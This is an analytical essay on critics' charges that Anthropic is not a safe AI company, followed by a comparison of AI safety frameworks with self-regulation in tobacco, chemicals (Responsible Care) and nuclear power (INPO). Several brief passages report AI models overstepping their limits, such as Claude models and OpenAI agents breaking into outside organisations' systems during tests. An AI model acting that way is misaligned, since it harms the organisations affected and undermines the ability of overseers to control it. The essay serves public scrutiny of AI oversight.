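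The list included people who want AI development to slow down, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and people who want it to go as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement for that purpose under the name Beff Jezos. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said they all saw the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This suggests how people who want opposite things to happen next could sign the same sentence about amassing power. Someone like Tegmark thinks Anthropic is building something too dangerous for anyone to build, while an accelerationist is more likely to object to a few companies using talk of danger to keep control of the technology and the rules about it.

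The statement first charges that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement "yet races to build it first". The filing largely supports this, since Anthropic uses it to promote the process to investors as an advantage. Tegmark went further, telling The National that the company warned of extinction in public while boasting to prospective investors "in private". He is wrong about "in private", since anyone can read the prospectus. Anthropic's defence is the founders' original bet, which explains why the company is racing but doesn't dispute that it is.

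Anthropic has also been accused of using its reputation to court investors, staff and the public while weakening its commitments. It did weaken them in February. Mint describes the accusation as one of "quietly stepping back", but "quietly" is only partly accurate. Anthropic announced the end of its pause pledge at length, though Zhu found that its account omitted many smaller changes. Hendrycks argued that a company can't convincingly call itself safe while it weakens earlier promises, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). This is too strong as a general rule, since some promises deserve to be replaced, but it applies better to the pause pledge, the promise that most clearly distinguished Anthropic from an ordinary developer.

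A better example of safety-washing comes from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, who drew up his own list of complaints a few weeks earlier. After Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this explanation. The misconfiguration was real, and Anthropic had disclosed the incidents itself. But it gave legislators a more comforting explanation than it was prepared to defend, on the subject where they had most reason to rely on it.

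The evidence for the charge that Anthropic lobbies for self-serving regulation is mixed, and includes the company's support for California's SB 53 and the leaked federal draft. The charge of amassing power is the hardest to assess. Seven founders control half the votes in a company worth well over a trillion dollars, and on the first day of trading Dario Amodei's fortune rose from just over $14 billion to $22.7 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, though the pledge is voluntary. Anthropic has also promised at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. These gifts would reduce the founders' wealth but not their control, because the share that carries their votes has no economic value to give away.

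Anthropic did not immediately reply to The National's request for comment. Amodei had already answered Calvin at length. He described several items on Calvin's list, such as the computing deals, as ordinary and offered his own list, which included Anthropic's support for export controls and its aggressive filtering of biological questions, which turns away paying customers. Some of the statement's signatories compete with Anthropic or might prefer weaker rules, which is a reason to check their claims but doesn't make those claims false.

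The statement's best-known sentence, "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", can mean either that Anthropic is less safe than its rivals or that nobody should consider its work safe enough. The available gradings contradict the first reading. The Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, had ranked Anthropic first among nine companies that summer. But the institute gave it a C+, which rather supports the second reading, as does Hubinger's remark that there is no plan yet. For an engineer choosing between employers, who needs to know which company is best, awestover's advice may well be sound. But a government deciding whether anyone should train the next model needs to know whether the best company is safe enough, and Anthropic's own staff have given some of the most worrying answers to that question.

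## Tobacco, chemicals and nuclear power: three industries that vouched for themselves

It will be years before anyone knows how well the AI companies have kept their promises about safety. Other industries made similar promises decades ago, asking the public to trust them to deal with dangers they had created, and courts, economists and historians have since examined the results. American cigarette makers promised in 1954 to pay for research into the dangers of smoking. The owners of American nuclear power stations set up an organisation in 1979 to inspect one another's plants, and American chemical companies adopted a common code of conduct ten years later.

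### Cigarette makers and the promise of research

In December 1953 the heads of the biggest US tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response to research that linked smoking with lung cancer. The meeting produced the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. According to the *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* page on Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the industry, Hill & Knowlton ran the committee for the companies, one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building.

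One of the committee's first acts was to publish a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", on 4 January 1954. It ran in more than 400 newspapers and was aimed at about 43 million people, roughly a quarter of the US population. *Jan. 4, 1954*, a short account in an archive of tobacco documents, identifies the sponsors as 14 tobacco companies and trade associations.

In the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers* (1954), the tobacco companies cast doubt on recent experiments with mice and said they believed their products were not harmful. They also said they put people's health above every other consideration in their business. They promised to fund research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", on top of what each company was already spending, and to set up a joint group with "a scientist of unimpeachable integrity"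 in charge of its research.

A smoker in 1954 had no obvious reason to dismiss the tobacco companies' offer. They promised money and a respected scientist to oversee how the committee spent it, which is more than many voluntary commitments include. The weakness was that the companies decided which of their own findings to publish, and nobody outside could see the rest.

Internal documents that came out decades later showed that people in the tobacco industry doubted the scientific value of the research programme they were paying for. The documents also showed that companies often kept quiet about findings that implicated smoking in disease, and knew that their customers were misinformed about the risks.

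The programme could help the companies without ever showing that cigarettes were safe. They only needed the question to stay open, because a smoker who believes scientists are still working on it has a reason to put off quitting. "We need more research" is also nearly always true, so critics found it hard to call the companies liars for saying it. Keeping the promise properly would have meant publishing results that drove customers away, and the companies had made no promise about what they would do in that case.

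The US government sued the main cigarette makers in 1999 under a law Congress had written against organised crime. In August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking. An appeals court had already barred her from making them hand over their past profits, so her remedies mostly concerned the future. She banned misleading descriptions such as "light" and ordered the companies to publish corrections. After further appeals, the corrections began to appear in newspapers and on television in 2017, 63 years after the advertisement.

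### Does technology money work like tobacco money?

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) argue that large technology companies fund universities much as tobacco companies did. They say this funding can help a company look socially responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, steer which questions individual scientists study, and find sympathetic academics it can use later. They want universities to discuss whether to take such money and on what conditions.

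This can happen without any scientist being dishonest. Suppose 50 researchers study the harms of a technology and 50 study its benefits, and each publishes one sound paper a year. A company then pays for assistants who help 25 of the researchers on benefits publish three papers each. There are now 100 papers a year on benefits and 50 on harms, all of them sound. An official who counted papers would get the wrong impression of the risk.

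But a resemblance between two industries' strategies is weaker evidence than the documents that discredited the tobacco companies, which revealed what those companies knew and when. Abdalla and Abdalla's comparison suggests that technology companies have a similar means of influence. That is a good reason for universities to ask about funding, but it doesn't show that the companies hid results. The comparison also covers Big Tech in general, not just the few laboratories with safety missions.

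A more obvious problem with the comparison is that tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while several AI companies advertise that theirs might be. Evan Hubinger, while working at Anthropic, publicly put the chance that the AI industry would kill everyone within a decade above 10%. No cigarette maker in 1954 would have let its head of research say anything similar about its own industry. A critic who says that AI companies are just like tobacco companies has to explain why they keep warning that their own products could be catastrophic.

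This objection mostly defeats the charge of denial about catastrophe, but it does little to answer the charge about harms that are already happening. A company can be frank about a danger that may arrive in ten years and evasive about an incident last month, as Anthropic arguably was when it first explained its models' break-ins to Congress. A tobacco-style secret is also most likely to concern present harms, because a company can know from its own records how often its chatbot has given dangerous advice, whereas nobody knows whether superintelligence will be safe.

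The objection also doesn't address companies' control over their own research. The tobacco companies offered theirs as a reason for others to be patient, and they controlled what people learned from it. An AI company that publishes a great deal of worrying research still decides what to leave out.

### The chemical industry's code of conduct

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The accident damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Industry polls showed that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant, so careful companies also lost public trust when another company was careless.

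Nash studied the environmental codes of US trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted its code, Responsible Care, in October 1989, four years after Canadian producers started a programme of the same name. Its stated purposes were to improve members' environmental and safety performance and thereby the public's opinion of them. All members had to take part.

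Members had to follow ten guiding principles and six codes containing more than 100 management practices, according to King and Lenox's 2000 study, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but not to achieve particular results. Under the pollution code, for example, a company had to reduce waste continually, but it could choose the amount and the method. King and Lenox point out that a programme to use less paper in the offices could have satisfied this requirement.

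Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to verify the report. The association's policy was to expel members who persistently ignored the code, but it had never expelled one when King and Lenox wrote. One member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, since it often limits how far competitors can punish one another.

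The programme nevertheless won a lot of trust. Some socially responsible investment funds rewarded companies that adopted such codes, and government officials suggested supporting the codes. Two years after King and Lenox published their results, a defender of Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that a world summit on sustainable development in Johannesburg had just recognised the programme as one of the leading initiatives of its type.

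### What happened to the members' pollution

Outsiders could check the chemical companies because of a law unrelated to the code. Since 1987, US factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the federal government, which publishes the figures. King and Lenox used the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Of these companies, 130 were in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox compared them with the companies outside the programme.

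King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated the pollution expected from a plant of a given size in a given line of business, and scored each plant by how far its pollution was above or below that estimate. A company's score was the average for its plants, with larger plants counting for more.

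They found that companies were more likely to be members if they were dirty for their size and line of business, in a dirtier line of business, large, or well known. Members then improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The gap was modest, at 0.045 points a year, or about a ninth of the standard deviation of companies' annual changes.

The contrast is clearer in total emissions. After the programme began, the annual rate at which non-members cut their toxic emissions rose by about 10.8 percentage points, allowing for size and other differences, while the rate for members rose by only about 1.7 points. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have improved non-members' performance more than members', perhaps because campaigners focused on companies that hadn't joined.

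The industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the period, and members' scores did improve, though more slowly. That slower improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left the programme during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were therefore more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had made things worse.

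A company might also join because it expects trouble cutting pollution and hopes to learn from the other members. The code would then be blamed for slow progress that the company's own problems caused. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to separate the code's effect from the effect of those problems by using instrumental variables. This technique requires something that makes a company more likely to join but does not directly affect pollution at the plant under study.

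Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier version of the study, explain the idea with the company Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow, because it is already doing some of the work. That makes it more likely that Dow's plant in Louisiana will be in the programme too, although nobody has put any pressure on Louisiana. The researchers can then see what membership does to plants like the one in Louisiana. (This assumes that Dow doesn't simply copy the cleaner process from New Jersey, which is debatable, though they used statistical tests to look for problems of this kind.)

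The published study covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with statistically equivalent plants whose owners were not members. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset about three and a half years of progress. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, mostly found no difference but found increases of 7% to 9% in some calculations. The size of the effect is uncertain, but neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

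### Why a code without penalties attracts poor performers

According to King and Lenox, dirty companies are keen to join an environmental programme partly because membership is a form of insurance. A member that is sued or has an accident can say that it followed the industry's accepted practice. This defence is most useful to the companies most likely to face lawsuits and accidents.

In an invented example, pressure from campaigners and regulators costs a clean company 2 units a year and a dirty one 10. Outsiders think better of members, so membership halves this cost. Dues are 2 units. The clean company would save 1 unit by joining, which is less than the dues, so it stays out. The dirty company would save 5, so it joins. The cleanup that the code requires would cost it another 4 units. If nobody checks, it can skip the work and be 3 units better off. If an inspector makes it do the work,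 membership costs 6 units and saves 5, so the company is better off outside.

Economists call the first part of this problem adverse selection, because the badge attracts the wrong companies, and the second part moral hazard, because members can neglect the work once they have the badge. Some careful companies also joined Responsible Care for good reasons. A company as large as DuPont has so much to lose from the industry's bad reputation that it may gain from improving the industry even if others do nothing. But its membership makes the badge more valuable to poor performers, who can tell the public they belong to the same programme as DuPont.

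King and Lenox designed their study to test whether informal pressure could solve the problem without penalties. Chief executives might shame a laggard at a meeting, for example, or companies might pick up better habits from one another. For pollution, these influences were evidently not strong enough.

The results for accidents seem to have been better. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covered 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years, and later researchers list it among the studies in which self-regulation improved members' performance. One likely reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. Companies already had a strong incentive to prevent accidents, so shared advice on prevention may have been enough.

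The industry later added outside checks. By 2002 it had a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, and from 2005 it required every member to be independently certified, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains. King believes that his research with Lenox contributed to the reform, and in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* he cites a federal government report that credits the research with a direct role. The pollution figures in both studies predate certification, so they are not evidence against the reformed programme. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's warning likewise concerns codes modelled on the version before 2002.

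King and Lenox also noticed that the chemical companies were protecting a shared reputation, rather than a shared resource like the fish that fishermen protect when they agree to limit their catch. Trade associations are quite good at persuasion, so the companies could protect that reputation either by polluting less or by convincing people that they did.

### How nuclear utilities came to inspect one another

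The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had a similar effect on the nuclear industry's reputation. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence and to obey stricter government rules. That December the companies that owned nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly to escape tougher regulation. Their motives were therefore not obviously purer than the chemical companies'.

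The main account of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes a "surprising success of self-regulation". The title refers to the risk that an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owners of the best. Rees's publisher says the book draws on well over a hundred interviews.

INPO's inspections are much more demanding than a signed self-assessment. In about 2010, it visited each of the 66 nuclear sites in the United States every two years. A team of around 20 people prepared for two weeks and spent two more on site. The team included permanent staff, people on loan from the industry for a year and a half or more, and employees of other nuclear companies who joined for that one inspection. Experienced reactor operators are hard to fool about how a control room should work. The visitors also took good ideas back to their own companies.

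INPO grades the plants and announces the best and worst at an annual meeting of the industry's chief executives, a practice that people have called management by embarrassment. It examines head offices as well as plants. If a plant's managers ignore its findings, INPO can take them to the chief executive. Its board, made up of industry executives, has rarely overruled its staff.

Insurers also inspect the plants, and a company that lost its insurance would struggle to run a reactor. To make that threat more explicit, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, recommended in 1992 that the industry publicly name chronic poor performers and that those performers risk losing their insurance.

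The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, stands behind INPO. Rees, quoted by King and Lenox, called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO doesn't need a penalty of its own if a plant that ignores it may soon have to deal with the commission.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

The Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania is the best-known example of INPO pressing a company to change. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter that the company's president, Austin (1988), forwarded to the commission. Inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's top executives. They returned a year later, earlier than normal, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". INPO gave the plant a 5, its lowest rating. The rating improved to 4 after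 the next inspection, in October 1986.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 over a series of errors by operators, according to a commission document. That November the commission's chairman met the chief executive privately to express his concern. On 31 March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators had been sleeping on shift.

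The company's internal investigation suggested that the problem was widespread. Witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room. At least one described a time when everyone in the control room was asleep.

INPO's influence is easiest to see after the shutdown. The company's executives treated the trouble as a problem with the plant, while INPO thought it originated in head office. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the company's board that corporate management had not fundamentally changed its approach. INPO inspected the plant again in September and put it back in the lowest category. When inspectors presented their findings in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, whether they realised that the company had just reorganised. Pate thought a reorganisation solved little if the same people moved to new positions.

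Pate sent his long letter to the board committee on 11 January 1988. INPO normally keeps its assessments confidential, but it asked for this letter to be made public because the situation was so serious. Austin forwarded it to the commission on 29 January, commenting that it raised "no new substantive issues". Austin resigned five days later, according to testimony by Three Mile Island Alert (2019), a campaign group. Later that year the commission fined the company again. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1988) confirmed in a letter that this was the largest penalty it had ever imposed on a utility.

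INPO found the problem early, understood it better than the company did and probably helped to force a change of management. But Peach Bottom kept running for more than a year after INPO first gave it the lowest rating. INPO privately warned executives for more than two years, but operators still slept on duty, and the government eventually ordered the plant to close.

### How much credit INPO deserves

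US nuclear plants became much safer in the decades after Three Mile Island, and a presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended INPO as a model for offshore drilling. INPO's contribution to the improvement is hard to measure because there are no similar American reactors outside the programme to compare. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with chemical companies that stayed out. In a concentrated industry, however, almost all companies tend to join a programme at about the same time, which Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note makes its effects difficult to identify.

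Several other things changed at the same time. The government tightened its own oversight after the accident. The companies also had financial reasons to run their plants better, since a reactor that keeps shutting down unexpectedly earns less. Rees's interviews are good evidence of how people in the industry understood the change, but people who live through a reform may give it too much credit.

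INPO's secrecy makes the question harder. It fought the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader in court for nine years to keep its assessments private. Its reason, that operators speak more freely if the public won't read what they say, is respectable. But in 1985 a report the industry had commissioned recommended publicly naming both the excellent plants and those that needed special attention, and this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. Rees obtained INPO documents through the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company that has to answer requests for information because the federal government owns it.

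The system also failed at least once after it was well established. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid. Later reviews concluded that the plant and the commission could have prevented this by following their own procedures. The company had good reason to fear an accident, but neither it nor the industry's inspectorate stopped the damage.

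### Which of these industries AI resembles

| | Tobacco | Chemicals | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claim** | Health comes first, and the industry will fund honest research | Members will keep improving their environmental and safety performance | Plant owners will hold one another to high standards |
| **Checker** | Nobody with access to the companies' own findings, until documents came out decades later | The companies themselves at first, although the law made their emissions public | INPO, the insurers and a federal regulator |
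| **Penalty** | None for decades, then an order to publish corrections | Expulsion, which the association had not used by 2000 | Embarrassment, pressure on executives and boards, fines and shutdown |
| **Result** | The companies hid evidence of harm | Members cut pollution no faster than others, and perhaps more slowly, but seem to have improved on accidents | Plants became much safer, though INPO's share of the credit is uncertain |

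AI safety frameworks most resemble Responsible Care before certification. They mostly describe what a company will do, and the company usually judges whether it has done so. AI companies also share a reputation, as the chemical companies did. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians questioned the whole industry. The voluntary commitments to the White House also attracted some companies that published little to show they were keeping them.

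The chemical industry differed in that its results could be measured, in pounds of emissions. Companies had to report their emissions whether or not they belonged to the programme, which allowed two economists, King and Lenox, to discover that the code wasn't working. They warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and AI is now one of them. No public record shows how often each developer's models have helped with a crime or escaped their limits, and for the worst dangers there may be nothing to count until it is too late. Laws that require companies to report incidents, such as California's SB 53, could start such a record.

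AI companies prefer the nuclear comparison. Anthropic, for example, likened its tests to radiation monitoring. The comparison fits in some ways, because there are only a few frontier developers, they employ many of the people who understand the technology, and a disaster at one would hurt them all. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* cites the number of companies as one reason INPO would be hard to copy in the oil industry, which has many more than the 26 utilities that owned all the US reactors.

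The analogy is weakest on competition. Government regulation limited economic competition between nuclear utilities, so a utility risked little by lending an engineer to inspect another's plant. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn commercially valuable information. The AI companies would probably have to rely on inspectors from outside the industry, who might know less. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let such evaluators in, but a company that volunteers for inspection can usually end it.

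Inspectors at AI companies would also disagree more about what they found. Everyone knows that a reactor operator shouldn't be asleep, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about what a safely run training programme looks like, especially for systems that don't yet exist. Some failures would be just as obvious, though, such as an evaluation that accidentally gives a model access to the open internet.

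The tobacco case is useful for judging what AI companies say about their research, but it is a poor guide to what they say about catastrophe. A journalist might ask an AI company what research it has chosen not to publish. Smokers needed to know the same thing about tobacco companies in 1954, but the answer took decades to emerge, through documents the tobacco companies had never meant to release.

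Compared with these examples, American AI most clearly lacks an agency that licenses models as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors. An outside evaluator who found the equivalent of sleeping operators at an AI company could warn the chief executive and then the board, as Pate did, but would have no such commission to turn to. Pate's warnings began more than two years before the commission shut Peach Bottom down.
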